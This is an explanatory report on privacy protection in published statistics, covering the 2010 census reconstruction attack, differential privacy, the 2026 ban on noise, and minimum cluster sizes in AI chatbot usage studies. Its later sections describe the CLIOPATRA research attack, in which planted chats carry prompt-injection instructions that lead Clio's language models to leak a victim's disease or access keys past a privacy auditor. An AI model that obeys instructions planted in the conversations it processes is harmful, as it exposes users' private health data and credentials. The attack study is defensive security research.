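Desfontaines notes in *Privacy attacks on statistical data* that this result later became known as the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery. The result assumes that the attacker can get answers about many suitable groups and knows who is in each, conditions that are harder to meet with an agency's fixed tables. *Anonymization*, a survey of the field, found only one documented case in which this kind of reconstruction succeeded against real published tables: the US Census Bureau's attack on its own 2010 census.

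### The attack on the 2010 census

The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for individual census blocks, the smallest areas it uses. It protected the data by swapping some households' records between areas before making the tables, but set no minimum number of people per block. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident, and anyone could combine three tables to find him described as a white, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29.

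Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. These contained about 5 billion statistics that could not be calculated from one another. The researchers, many of them at the Census Bureau, turned the statistics into equations and used standard optimization software to find individual records that fitted them. Each record gave a person's block, sex, age and race, and whether the person was Hispanic.

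One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. The tables gave their sexes and age groups and showed that 12 were black, four were white and none were Hispanic. Another table showed that the white residents were a man aged 67 to 69, a woman aged 55 to 59 and two women aged 70 to 74. Only one set of 16 records fits all these facts, so the block's only man in his late sixties had to be white. Anyone who knew his name, address and age could find his record.

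The tables already gave the number of people of each sex in each of 38 age groups on every block in the country, so the difficult part was working out their race and ethnicity. The researchers found that only one solution was possible for 70% of inhabited blocks, which contained 97 million people. Across all blocks, no alternative solution could change more than 20.1% of the records.

An earlier version of the attack used 32 sets of tables and found a single solution for 83 million people. Two more sets, both about race, added 14 million.

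The reconstructed records matched the census responses for 91.9% of people when the researchers compared age groups, and for 46.6% when they required the exact age. *Equitable differential privacy* describes a similar early figure, 46.48%, as the share of people the Bureau had re-identified, but reconstructing a record doesn't reveal whose it is.

The researchers attached names to the reconstructed records by matching them on block, sex and age to two lists of named people. One was commercial data from around 2010, which was often inaccurate. The other contained the sex, age and location that people had given in the census, to simulate an attacker with excellent information. A re-identification counted as correct if the reconstructed record gave the named person's true race and ethnicity.

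| | Commercial list | Accurate list |
|---|---|---|
| People on the list | 286.7 million | 276.0 million |
| Matched to a reconstructed record | 166.1 million | 267.8 million |
| Correctly re-identified | 68.5 million | 208.5 million |
| Share of the list correctly re-identified | 23.9% | 75.5% |
| Share of matches that were correct | 41.2% | 77.9% |

### How much was guesswork

The Bureau had announced earlier results before it published the full study. According to *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), an attacker with accurate names and addresses could correctly re-identify about 180 million people, or 58% of the population. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

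Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau hadn't checked how many matches would occur by chance. They compared this to running a clinical trial without a control group. In their own simulation, random guessing produced most of the matches the Bureau had reported. Ruggles later argued that a private investigator would give up on reconstructed data after realizing most of it was wrong. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* proposed an even simpler comparison, guessing that everyone belongs to the most common racial and ethnic group on their block.

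Abowd and colleagues tried that guess too. With the commercial list, the guess was right for 45.9% of matched people and the reconstruction for 41.2%. With the accurate list, the figures were 76.6% and 77.9%. The critics were therefore right that the national totals do little to show whether the tables exposed anyone's answers.

The researchers replied that a correct inference isn't necessarily a breach of confidentiality. If 96.7% of a county's residents are white, anyone can guess that a particular resident is white, whether or not that person answered the census. A better test is whether an attacker can learn something that depends on the person's own response. The researchers therefore looked at people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block. They included only blocks with a single possible solution, and only people who had no one else of their sex and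 age group on the block.

About 3.4 million people met these conditions. With the accurate list, the attack matched 2.4 million of them to a record and was right for 95.2% of those. Guessing the most common group was right 2.5% of the time, and guessing in proportion to the block's population was right 20.2%. With the commercial list, the attack beat guessing by a similarly wide margin, although that list covered far fewer of these people.

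This comparison supplies the control group that Ruggles and Van Riper asked for, and chance can't explain the result. An attacker could also identify these people as especially vulnerable from the published tables alone. But they make up about 1% of the population, compared with the 58% in the earlier announcement.

Muralidhar (2022) raised a different objection in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, arguing that so many sets of records could fit the tables that the Bureau had no reason to trust the one it happened to find. The later results resolve this objection only for the 70% of blocks where a single set of records fits the tables.

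The practical harm is uncertain. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, found no documented case of anyone outside the Bureau using census data to reveal an identified person's responses. Neighbours can often guess someone's race without consulting a table. Abowd and colleagues argue that the same method could reveal more sensitive facts, such as a same-sex marriage or a child's adoption, but they didn't reconstruct those facts.

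The attack is also weaker evidence against floors than against aggregation in general. It shows that many tables that each reveal little can identify people when combined, but not how well the attack would have worked with a floor. If the Bureau had withheld every count below three, it would have hidden nearly all the age counts for the block in Alabama.

### Undoing the coarsening

A publisher normally makes a table no coarser than its rule requires, to keep it useful. Cohen showed that this can itself help an attacker. Suppose a dataset contains four people, and the publisher wants to make it 2-anonymous by hiding as few values as possible:

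| Old | Rich | Published "old" | Published "rich" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Hidden |
| No | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Hidden |
| No | No | No | No |

If both old people had been rich, or neither had been, their records would already have matched and the publisher wouldn't have needed to hide anything. So a reader can infer that exactly one of them is rich. The reader doesn't know which one, but has recovered the original set of records, in which each old person's record is unique. Someone who knows which of them is poor can conclude that the other is rich.

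Cohen calls this downcoding and proved that it can work on a much larger scale. For any k, there are datasets and coarsening schemes that let an attacker recover many of the hidden details if the publisher coarsens no more than necessary. In one construction, the attacker can almost always recover every value in every record. With enough attributes, this works even if k equals the number of people in the dataset, so that all the published records must look the same. ℓ-diversity and t-closeness don't prevent the attack, because it still works when every attribute is a quasi-identifier.

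These theorems prove that vulnerable datasets exist, not that they are common. The construction that recovers everything is contrived. Cohen considers another construction fairly natural, but it recovers only part of the data. Cohen didn't test the attack on real anonymization software, and knew of no package that guaranteed to coarsen data no more than necessary. A publisher could remove this particular clue by choosing age bands and other categories without looking at the records, but would probably have to give up more detail.

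### Why a higher minimum doesn't limit the total

Raising k makes many of these attacks harder. Ganta and colleagues found that it reduced the share of people whose occupations they could recover. Adding a third and fourth release exposed many more people when groups were small, but made little difference when groups were larger.

But a long enough series of releases can expose people even if the groups are enormous. Suppose a system randomly divides N people into new cohorts of k each week. Each person gets one of N/k possible cohort labels each week, so there are (N/k)ᵗ possible sequences of labels after t weeks. The table shows how long it takes for more than 95% of 100 million people to have a unique sequence.

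| Cohort size | Number of cohorts | Weeks until more than 95% are unique |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50,000 | 2 |
| 20,000 | 5,000 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 5 |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 10 |

Making the cohorts 5,000 times as large gives people only eight more weeks before they can be singled out. With real cohorts it would take longer, because browsing habits persist and people often stay in similar cohorts. But if the labels keep providing new information, a higher minimum only delays the point at which people can be singled out. The labels reveal nothing only if everyone is in the same cohort, which makes them useless to advertisers.

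An operator could limit the number of releases instead, but group size doesn't show how many releases are safe. Two counts can expose the woman in the engineering department, while a thousand copies of the same count reveal no more than one copy does. The operator therefore needs a way to measure how much each release could reveal about a person and to add up those amounts, which differential privacy provides.

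## Differential privacy as a replacement for the bare count

Differential privacy limits how much any published result can depend on one person's data. It compares what a system might publish with and without that person's data, and it sets no minimum group size. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006, three years after Dinur and Nissim proved that even slightly wrong counts can reveal a whole database.

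The system, called M, has to use some randomness, so each possible output has a probability. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset with one person's data added or removed. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, about 2.7 when ε is 1, and about 22,000 when ε is 10.

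Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain employee has a loan from the company, and already knows whether everybody else has one. If the system publishes a count of loans with ε = 1, the manager's estimate can rise to 73% or fall to 27%, but no further. With ε = 0.1, it stays between 47% and 53%. With ε = 5, it could reach 99%.

These limits hold no matter what the attacker knows or how much computing power they have. Unlike an agency that uses the p-percent rule, the operator can also publish its settings and code without weakening the protection.

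### The engineers again

Desfontaines describes the usual way to achieve differential privacy, which is to limit how much one person can affect a statistic and then add carefully calibrated noise. The noise often comes from the Laplace distribution, in which small errors are common and large ones become exponentially rarer. An error of x has a probability density of

(1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b)

where b sets the typical size of the error. If one person can change a total by at most Δ, then b = Δ/ε is enough. Moving the total by Δ changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which is e^ε.

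In the company example, a manager subtracted the men's total salary from the whole group's and learned that the only woman among 25 engineers earned 83,000 dollars. Suppose the personnel system counts any salary above 150,000 dollars as 150,000, so Δ is 150,000. With ε = 1 for each answer, b is also 150,000. In one run, the noise added to the salary totals might be −60,000 for the 25 engineers and +90,000 for the 24 men. The manager would then see averages of 68,600 and 74,250 dollars instead of 71,000 and 70,500, and the same subtraction would give minus 67,000 dollars for the woman's salary. Over many runs, the estimates would have a standard deviation of 300,000 dollars, which is far too large to reveal her pay.

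The averages remain somewhat useful. The standard deviation of the error is about 8,500 dollars for the 25 engineers and 1,060 dollars for the whole company of 200.

### The privacy budget

Noise would protect nobody for long if the manager could keep asking. After 10,000 answers to each question, all with fresh noise, the manager could average the errors away and estimate the woman's salary to within about 3,000 dollars. The system therefore has to keep track of the total loss. If it gives answers with losses of ε₁, ε₂ and so on up to εₖ, the combined loss is at most

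ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

Two answers with ε = 1 each have a combined loss of at most 2, and 10,000 such answers have a combined loss of at most 10,000. This limit holds for any mix of questions, including the overlapping cohorts and tables that defeat a minimum group size. Losses don't add up across answers about separate groups. Each employee belongs to only one department, so the system can publish all five department averages with ε = 1 each for a total loss of 1.

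A privacy budget is the most that this sum may reach across all releases from the same data. Once the sum reaches that limit, the system must stop answering. Unlike a query auditor's refusals, this refusal reveals nothing, because the system can decide when to stop without looking at the salaries. But all the managers have to share one budget, or two of them could combine their answers to get around the limit.

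The budget also leaves a small company with little it can safely publish. If the toy company allows a total privacy loss of 1 and expects 20 questions, each answer gets ε = 0.05 and needs 20 times as much noise as a single answer using the whole budget. Even the average for all 200 employees would then typically be off by about 21,000 dollars. In a company with 20,000 employees, the same noise would shift the average by about 210 dollars.

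### A floor with noise

Adding noise to a count doesn't help if the count's existence is the secret. Suppose the personnel system lists every reason employees have given for medical leave, with a noisy number beside each. If only one employee has given HIV as a reason, HIV is on the list because of that employee, and the noise doesn't hide it.

A floor can prevent this if the system adds noise before it applies the floor. The system counts the employees behind each reason, adds Laplace noise with b = 1/ε, and publishes the row only if the noisy count exceeds

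T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε

The formula comes from the case of a single employee. That row appears only if the noise is greater than T − 1, which has a probability of ½ × e^(−ε(T − 1)). Setting this equal to a small number δ (delta) and solving for T gives the cut-off. The guarantee is slightly weaker than before, because the inequality now allows an extra δ:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, the cut-off is about 14.1. A plain floor of 14 is almost the same number, but it affects groups quite differently.

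| Employees behind the row | Chance of release, plain floor of 14 | Chance of release, noisy cut-off of 14.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in a million |
| 5 | 0 | About 1 in 18,000 |
| 13 | 0 | 16% |
| 14 | 100% | 44% |
| 20 | 100% | 99.9% |

A plain floor of 14 is stricter with very small groups, but one person's answer can determine whether a row appears. If a manager knows of 13 employees who gave a certain reason, or has created 13 fake ones, the row appears only if the target also gave it. With a noisy cut-off, the target's answer raises the chance of a row from 16% to 44%, a factor of 2.7, so the row's appearance does not prove that the target gave that reason. The published count is noisy too, so the manager cannot reliably find the target's answer by subtracting one count from another. The operator can also add up the privacy loss across all releases, which is not possible with a plain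 floor.

The cut-off of 14.1 assumes that each person counts once, in a single row. If an employee could appear in ten rows, the system would need ten times as much noise and a cut-off of about 155. Operators therefore often limit how many rows one person can contribute to.

Noise makes subtracting one result from another an unreliable way to single out a person, so protection depends less on the size of the group. This is probably why Google's Ads Data Hub accepts smaller groups when it adds noise than when it uses difference checks.

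### What the guarantee doesn't cover

Differential privacy limits what people can learn from data, but not whom they can contact. Even if OpenAI added noise to its count of an advertiser's matched users, an advertiser could still pad a list to meet the minimum size and reach one person. Noise therefore can't replace a minimum on how many people an ad reaches or how many receive the same message.

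Differential privacy also allows inferences from group patterns. If noisy statistics show that engineers aged 45 to 59 earn about 71,000 dollars, a manager can guess that the woman earns about that much. The guess would be nearly the same if the company had left her salary out of the data, so it hardly counts as a privacy loss. Such guesses can still harm people, for instance if an insurer charges everyone in a town more because a disease is common there.

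The protection is weaker for several people who share a secret. For a group of g people the factor is e^(gε), so when ε is 1, the limit for a family of four with an inherited disease is about 55, compared with 2.7 for one person. The protection also weakens over time. A company that publishes new salary figures every month with ε = 1 reaches a total ε of 120 in ten years. With tighter formulas, the total can grow roughly with the square root of the number of releases, provided each loss is small and the operator accepts a small δ. It still grows, so an operator that resets its budget every month sets no limit on what it reveals over the years.

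The noise distorts figures for small populations most. With ε = 1, a single count is off by one on average, whether it covers four people or 40,000. An agency that publishes millions of counts has to divide its privacy budget among them, so each needs much more noise, which may make figures for villages and small minorities useless long before those for cities.

### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau protected its census tables from 1990 to 2010 mainly by swapping households' records. After its own attack on the 2010 tables, it tried several alternatives and chose differential privacy for 2020. According to Desfontaines, the bureau made this choice because differential privacy kept the statistics most useful among the methods that stopped the attack, not because of the mathematics.

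The Bureau used an algorithm called TopDown, which adds noise to the national figures first and then works down to smaller areas, according to Reader Supported News' *The Republican Plan to Reform the Census*. The algorithm then adjusts the noisy counts so that smaller areas add up to larger ones and no count is negative. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that the Bureau added noise to the detailed data that states use to draw voting districts, but not to the state populations that determine each state's seats in Congress.

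The Census Bureau set a total ε of 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting data, which in theory allows an attacker's odds on a guess about someone to change by a factor of more than 300 million. That is the worst case for all the tables together, and a real attack would probably reveal much less, but the formal guarantee offers little assurance at that level. Desfontaines acknowledges that the Bureau chose its settings to keep the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of protection, not to provide a rock-solid guarantee. The case for the 2020 method therefore rests mostly on how well the noise defeats known attacks.

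Many data users were unhappy because the new method caused larger and more obvious errors than swapping had. Alabama sued in March 2021 to keep the noise out of the redistricting data, and 16 other states supported it. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) reports that a court denied the request in June, Alabama dropped the case, and the Bureau released the data in August.

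America First Legal, a group co-founded by President Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, backed another lawsuit in September 2025. The suit alleged that differential privacy and a method of estimating missing residents had cost Florida two seats in Congress, according to Columbia Gorge News. Differential privacy can't have cost Florida any seats, because the state totals contained no noise. The court dismissed the case in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late, according to Loyola Law School (2026). Michigan Public reports that the group has refiled the suit and still challenges the estimation method.

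### The ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department issued order DAO 216-26, which bans the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to their data. The two agencies may now only coarsen their data or, as a last resort, suppress figures. The department calls accurate and objective information its primary objective, but the order contains no evidence that noise has harmed a particular statistic.

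A department spokesperson told NPR, whose report Michigan Public carried, that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's data. She didn't respond when asked for examples. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) summarizes a fuller explanation that Census Bureau leaders gave at a statisticians' conference on August 2. The officials described a trade-off between detail, accuracy and confidentiality, and said that the right balance was a policy question and accuracy was now the priority. They also found noise hard to explain to data users.

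Supporters of the order regard coarsened figures as more transparent and easier to understand, according to Brookings' *What's the noise?* (2026). They have a point, because a table that puts a village's population between 40 and 60 gives a true range, whereas a noisy figure of 43 may be wrong and the reader can't see by how much. One commenter on Dwork's post cited Kiryas Joel, a village of Hasidic Jews in New York where the 2020 census reported 17 Native Americans. The commenter couldn't tell whether the 17 were real, a mistake on the forms or a product of the noise. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published the post on his blog, agreed that differential privacy can produce absurd-sounding results, such as precincts with negative numbers of people.

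Coarsened figures aren't necessarily more accurate than figures with added noise. Rounding counts to the nearest ten causes an average error of about 2.5 people, compared with one person for Laplace noise with ε = 1. The noise has no fixed maximum, but it exceeds five people less than 1% of the time. The Association of Public Data Users (APDU) also argues that modern methods often give more accurate results than rounding. Researchers who tested Facebook's estimates showed that rounding doesn't protect somebody whose presence changes the rounded count.

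Jarosz and colleagues report that the Bureau will still allow probabilistic rounding, which is random but leaves the underlying records unchanged. For example, it might round 64 to 60 with 60% probability and to 70 with 40% probability. This would make Facebook-style attacks less reliable, but it isn't a full substitute for noise. A group of exactly 60 people always appears as 60, so anyone who sees 70 knows the group has more than 60. Record swapping and most uses of synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the real ones) are no longer allowed.

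Dwork and six colleagues, including Abowd and Cohen, argue that the order will make statistics less useful, weaken protection, or both. They think coarsening is adequate for most national figures but not for detailed local ones, where someone can combine several coarse totals to expose a single business, as with the breweries. They also note that the ban affects much more than the 2020 census. The Bureau has used noise in its Quarterly Workforce Indicators since 2002 and differential privacy in its commuting data since 2008.

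Dwork and colleagues also allege a political motive. They quote the Center for Renewing America, founded by the White House budget director Russell Vought, which complained that under differential privacy "it will be impossible to ascertain the status of individuals", meaning their citizenship. The quotation is good evidence of what that group wanted but weaker evidence of why the Commerce Department acted. The order doesn't mention citizenship and leaves the confidentiality laws in force. But Jarosz and colleagues report that leaked plans for the 2030 census used the order to justify dropping questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation, which is unrelated to making published figures more accurate.

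The Bureau's acting director, George Cook, told the conference that the law still forbids publishing anything that would let someone re-identify people, including through reconstruction. If the Bureau must prevent reconstruction but can't add noise, it has to publish less detail. Desfontaines and Dwork's group make the same argument, and the officials' account of the trade-off supports it. Audience members objected that the department could have made accuracy the priority without choosing the method, which they considered a technical decision for the agencies' experts.

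### What the order has changed so far

In its August account, the Census Bureau called the order "a positive shift" but acknowledged that coarsening and suppression can reduce the data available for small areas and groups. The order's consequences differ widely between products, and it doesn't affect statistics that are already public. Bureau employees may still use noise in working papers and journal articles that carry a disclaimer.

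| Data | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| 2030 census | New protection methods, with trial data for public comment in mid-2027 |
| American Community Survey | Gradual change, complete by 2029 |
| County Business Patterns | Noise banned, alternatives under study |
| Data linking employers and households | Noise continues for now where agreements with states require it |
| Most economic indicators | Little or no change, because they already rely on suppression |

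Rural areas stand to lose the most. In Kansas, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, and APDU warns that even county figures may be hard to publish there. The redistricting data may also become much coarser. Bureau officials noted that the last redistricting file without noise, from 1980, had less detail on race, no count of voting-age people, and block figures for only some areas. Abowd told NPR that most mapmakers would probably find coarsened data unusable.

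The most visible effect so far was a delay to the American Community Survey, which collects data on subjects such as income, education and housing from a sample of households. The Bureau released the one-year results on October 29, about seven weeks later in the year than the date in the previous schedule (reproduced by the Delaware Office of State Planning Coordination, 2025). These were the survey's first results under the new policy, according to a post shared by the Census State Data Centers (2026).

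The survey has its own minimum sizes, which are based on everyone living in an area, not just the people who answered. An October bulletin from the Census Bureau (2026) lists minimums of 65,000 inhabitants for the main one-year estimates and 20,000 for a simpler set. Both are unchanged from the year before, so the Bureau didn't respond to the ban by excluding more areas from these estimates, although it may have cut detail within the tables.

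The five-year results matter more to small places because they combine enough interviews to describe areas below those minimums. On December 4, the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it was working towards releasing the 2021–2025 results in January 2027. It gave no exact date, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Targets January 2027 for 2021-2025 ACS 5-Year Estimates* (2026). The previous schedule also had the five-year results coming out in January, so that timing isn't in itself a sign of delay.

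Only one of the five years in the new release falls under the order, so the release will only partly show the effect on small areas. The first five-year results collected entirely under the new rules will cover 2025 to 2029. A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census, but the Bureau has already had to change its research plans, which assumed it could use noise.

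## Minimum cluster sizes in AI companies' usage studies

AI companies want to know what people use chatbots for, but users often tell chatbots about their health, debts and relationships. Anthropic therefore has Claude read the conversations and shows its researchers only descriptions of groups of similar conversations. Its tool, Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), sets a minimum size for each group and uses language models to remove private details.

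### How Anthropic Insights works

Suppose a 34-year-old woman in Leeds asks Claude whether a painkiller is safe with her kidney disease. *Clio* explains that a small model first extracts the answer to a question about the conversation, such as what the user wanted. Anthropic instructs the model to leave out names, places and other identifying details. The extracted answer might be that the user asked whether a painkiller was safe for someone with kidney disease.

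Another program turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar numbers into clusters. The tool then drops every cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. For each remaining cluster, a larger model reads 50 of its answers and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence summary. Finally, a model rates how well each summary protects privacy, from 1 (someone could easily identify an individual) to 5 (no identifying details), and the tool removes summaries rated 1 or 2.

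Everyone in a cluster about kidney disease has asked about kidney disease, so a larger cluster doesn't hide that fact about its members. The summaries protect people only if outsiders can't tell who is in a cluster, which depends on the models removing details that could identify members.

Anthropic tested this on 5,000 conversations, using an automated auditor to look for private information. The auditor found some in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the extracted answers and none of the final summaries.

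The minimum cluster size applies to research but not to enforcement. Anthropic tells users in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that a different version of the tool, used for safety, produces results that staff can link back to individual accounts. That version has no minimum cluster size, and Anthropic restricts the results to a small number of authorized staff.

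### Minimums at other companies

OpenAI publishes results from its usage research only if they combine data from at least 100 users, according to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a paper on attacking such systems. OpenAI's models sort conversations into categories that its researchers chose in advance, up to 333 per question. Fixed categories avoid the risk that a written summary will repeat a user's words, but researchers can't use them to discover unexpected uses.

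Google researchers set a minimum of 50 conversations per cluster when they studied how people create and edit images with the Gemini chatbot. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, describe this as a protection on top of differential privacy. By itself, the 50-conversation minimum would be weaker than a minimum of 50 users, because one person can have 50 conversations.

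### The 2026 pilot and its audit

In August, Anthropic (2026) announced the results of a pilot in which three outside teams used Anthropic Insights for their own studies. A Stanford lab studied how people work with AI, an Oxford lab studied how people feel while using it, and the research organization METR studied how much time coding agents save. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

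The teams wrote the questions and tested them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but received only summaries and counts of Claude conversations. Anthropic's staff read every summary before sharing it, and redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mostly because the summaries described how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

Anthropic also gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify someone. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the specialists couldn't re-identify any user. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the summary had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy violation, since many unrelated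 people use the project. It still plans to raise its minimums "substantially", though it doesn't give the new numbers, so that only very widely used tools could be identified this way.

Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that readers can sometimes recover a count that the tool has suppressed. In its example, a cluster contains 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium frustration. The tool withholds the remaining category, but a reader can subtract to find that exactly one conversation showed high frustration. The same method revealed the average salary in the toy company's Legal department. Anthropic counts the recovery as a harm only if it helps someone learn about an identifiable person or group.

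Anthropic isn't much concerned about attackers combining several studies, because each study uses its own random sample and time window. An outsider usually can't know whether a particular user is in even one of the samples, whereas Alice's employer knew she was in both hospitals' tables. Anthropic says it would reconsider if it ran several studies on one sample or followed users over time.

The company also recognizes that no single minimum cluster size is right for every topic. Narrowing a cluster to twenty identifiable people matters much more if they asked how to end a relationship than if they like swimming.

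### CLIOPATRA

The Imperial College team worked from finished summaries, while Annamalai and colleagues tested what an attacker could learn by padding a cluster with added conversations before Clio ran. Annamalai's team attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers and invented the victims' medical chats, so they didn't expose any real user.

In the main test, the attacker knows the victim's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to find out which of 47 diseases is in the victim's medical history. The minimum cluster size is 50 chats, so the attacker plants 49 about a patient who resembles the victim. If the victim's chat joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and the tool summarizes it. If no other chat does, the tool drops the cluster. The minimum therefore helps the attacker, because a summary suggests that the victim's chat is in the cluster.

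The planted chats also contain instructions to the models that process them, a technique called prompt injection. These instructions are meant to get identifying details through the extraction step and make the summary include the victim's medical history.

The researchers mixed the planted chats with 1,000 real ones from WildChat and repeated the test for 100 invented victims, using four families of models to run Clio. For comparison, a language model asked to guess each disease from the age, sex and symptom alone was right 22% of the time.

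| | Qwen | Gemma | LLaMA | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's chat joined the planted chats | 89% | 46% | 52% | 43% |
| Disease correct, using a text search of the summaries | 71% | 37% | 37% | 34% |
| Disease correct, using a language model to read the summaries | 81% | 44% | 42% | 39% |
| Victims for whom a cautious attacker gave an answer | 65% | 19% | 20% | 17% |
| Cautious attacker's answers that were correct | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

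The success rates for the text search and the language model include guesses about victims whose disease didn't appear in any summary. The cautious attacker answers only if the text search finds a disease in a matching summary. With Qwen, this attacker answered for 65% of victims and was almost always right. That is probably why the paper's abstract gives a success rate of "up to 65%" with nearly perfect precision, although the table contains figures of 71% and 81%.

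In the Claude results, which are the most relevant to Anthropic, the attacker could be confident about 17% of victims, and all of those answers were correct. The researchers used Claude Haiku 3, a model from 2024, for the extraction step. A newer model might remove more details or be harder to manipulate.

The attack became much less effective in larger samples, because the tool divided the chats into more clusters and the victim's chat was less likely to join the planted ones. Even when the attacker knew five symptoms, the share of victims exposed with Claude models fell from 26% among 1,000 chats to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The 2% figure is a rough estimate because it represents only two of 100 victims. The attacker's answers were still all correct, compared with 53% of guesses based on the five symptoms.

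The attack can expose access keys as well as medical facts. In a smaller test, the researchers invented 100 chats in which users asked for help building an app and included a random 24-character key. With Claude models and 1,000 other chats, the attacker recovered 56 of the keys, which nobody could have guessed. However, each victim's chat asked for the key to appear unchanged, which may have made it more likely to survive the extraction step.

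### The privacy auditor

The main test left out Clio's final check, an auditor that rates the summaries, so Annamalai and colleagues tested it separately on 163 summaries from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease. The auditor rejected none of them and gave more than half the highest rating. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor for all four model families didn't help.

The auditor had been 98% accurate on 1,237 examples in Anthropic's own tests. But the private information in those examples was inserted by Anthropic and consisted of details such as names, addresses and financial information. The summaries in the attack typically contained an age, a sex, symptoms and a disease. The auditor's explanations for its high ratings were that there were no names and that the medical details were generic. It checked for text that would identify somebody to any reader, but the attacker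 already knew whom the summary was about and needed only the disease.

Because a human reviewer might notice a summary that describes a single patient, the researchers also tried planted chats that produced innocuous-looking summaries. With Claude models, only about 15% of these summaries mentioned the victim's age, sex or symptoms, yet the attacker could still learn the victim's disease from them. The disguise barely reduced the number of victims exposed with Claude but reduced it considerably with Gemma.

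### Whether planting is practical

Anthropic thinks an attacker could plant chats, but that the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes a study's time window only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant chats or what question the researchers were asking. The planted chats would also have to survive random sampling, form a large enough cluster and pass automated and human review.

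Random sampling is probably the greatest obstacle to the attacker. If a study included one conversation in 100, the attacker would have to plant about 4,900 chats to get 49 into the sample. The victim's chat would still have only a 1% chance of being included, and the attacker could not raise that chance.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic's protection then depends on the attack being difficult rather than on a guarantee. They argue that giving outside researchers access creates new potential attackers, because a dishonest researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could know a study's design in advance. Anthropic scheduled METR's study to span the release of a new Claude model, so someone who knew the plan might have been able to predict the window. Annamalai and colleagues also cite Anthropic's reports that malicious users have very large numbers of conversations with Claude.

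Both sides have a point. A stranger is unlikely to learn about a particular person from a real study, and the results for 100,000 chats support Anthropic's view. But the Imperial College audit can't settle the question, because Anthropic's threat model was limited to outsiders working only from published data. Human review may also become harder to rely on, since Anthropic found the pilot slow and labour-intensive and hopes to run more studies.

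### Raising the minimum

Raising the minimum cluster size from 50 to 500 conversations would force an attacker to plant 499 conversations instead of 49. Software can easily write the extra ones, but honest researchers could no longer study topics with fewer than 500 conversations in the sample.

A higher minimum could also reduce the attacker's chance of success, because Clio's summarizing model reads only 50 answers from each cluster. In a cluster of 500, it would have a one-in-ten chance of reading the victim's. But in a test among 100,000 chats with Claude models, planting more chats didn't keep the victim's chat out of the cluster. The victim's chat joined the planted ones for 9% of victims when there were 1,000 planted chats, and for 5% when there were 49.

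A minimum number of accounts is harder to meet than a minimum number of chats, because an attacker has to create and maintain each account. Anthropic requires both, whereas the algorithm that Annamalai and colleagues tested counted only chats. But the attacker's work grows only in proportion to the number of accounts. People do run networks of automated accounts, and Anthropic has used Clio to find and ban such networks, so one that sent hundreds of similar medical questions might attract attention.

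### Urania

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tool, built by Google researchers, that offers differential privacy. The tool adds noise when it forms the clusters and again when it counts the conversations in each one, then drops clusters whose noisy count is too low. For each sampled conversation, a language model picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200. The tool adds noise to the keyword counts and gives only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the summary. That model receives no text from the conversations, so an attacker can't give it instructions by planting chats.

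Liu and colleagues measured the loss of coverage by checking how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The totals for ε in this table include the privacy loss from choosing the keywords.

| Setting | Total ε | Clusters | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest privacy tested | 17 | About 3,700 | 72% |
| Strongest privacy tested | 5 | About 300 | 8% |

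Urania covered only 91% of the topics even without noise, so noise caused most of the loss but not all of it. When a language model compared individual summaries, it chose Urania's over those from the copy of Clio 62 to 70% of the time, although it gave both very low scores for how well they described the original conversations.

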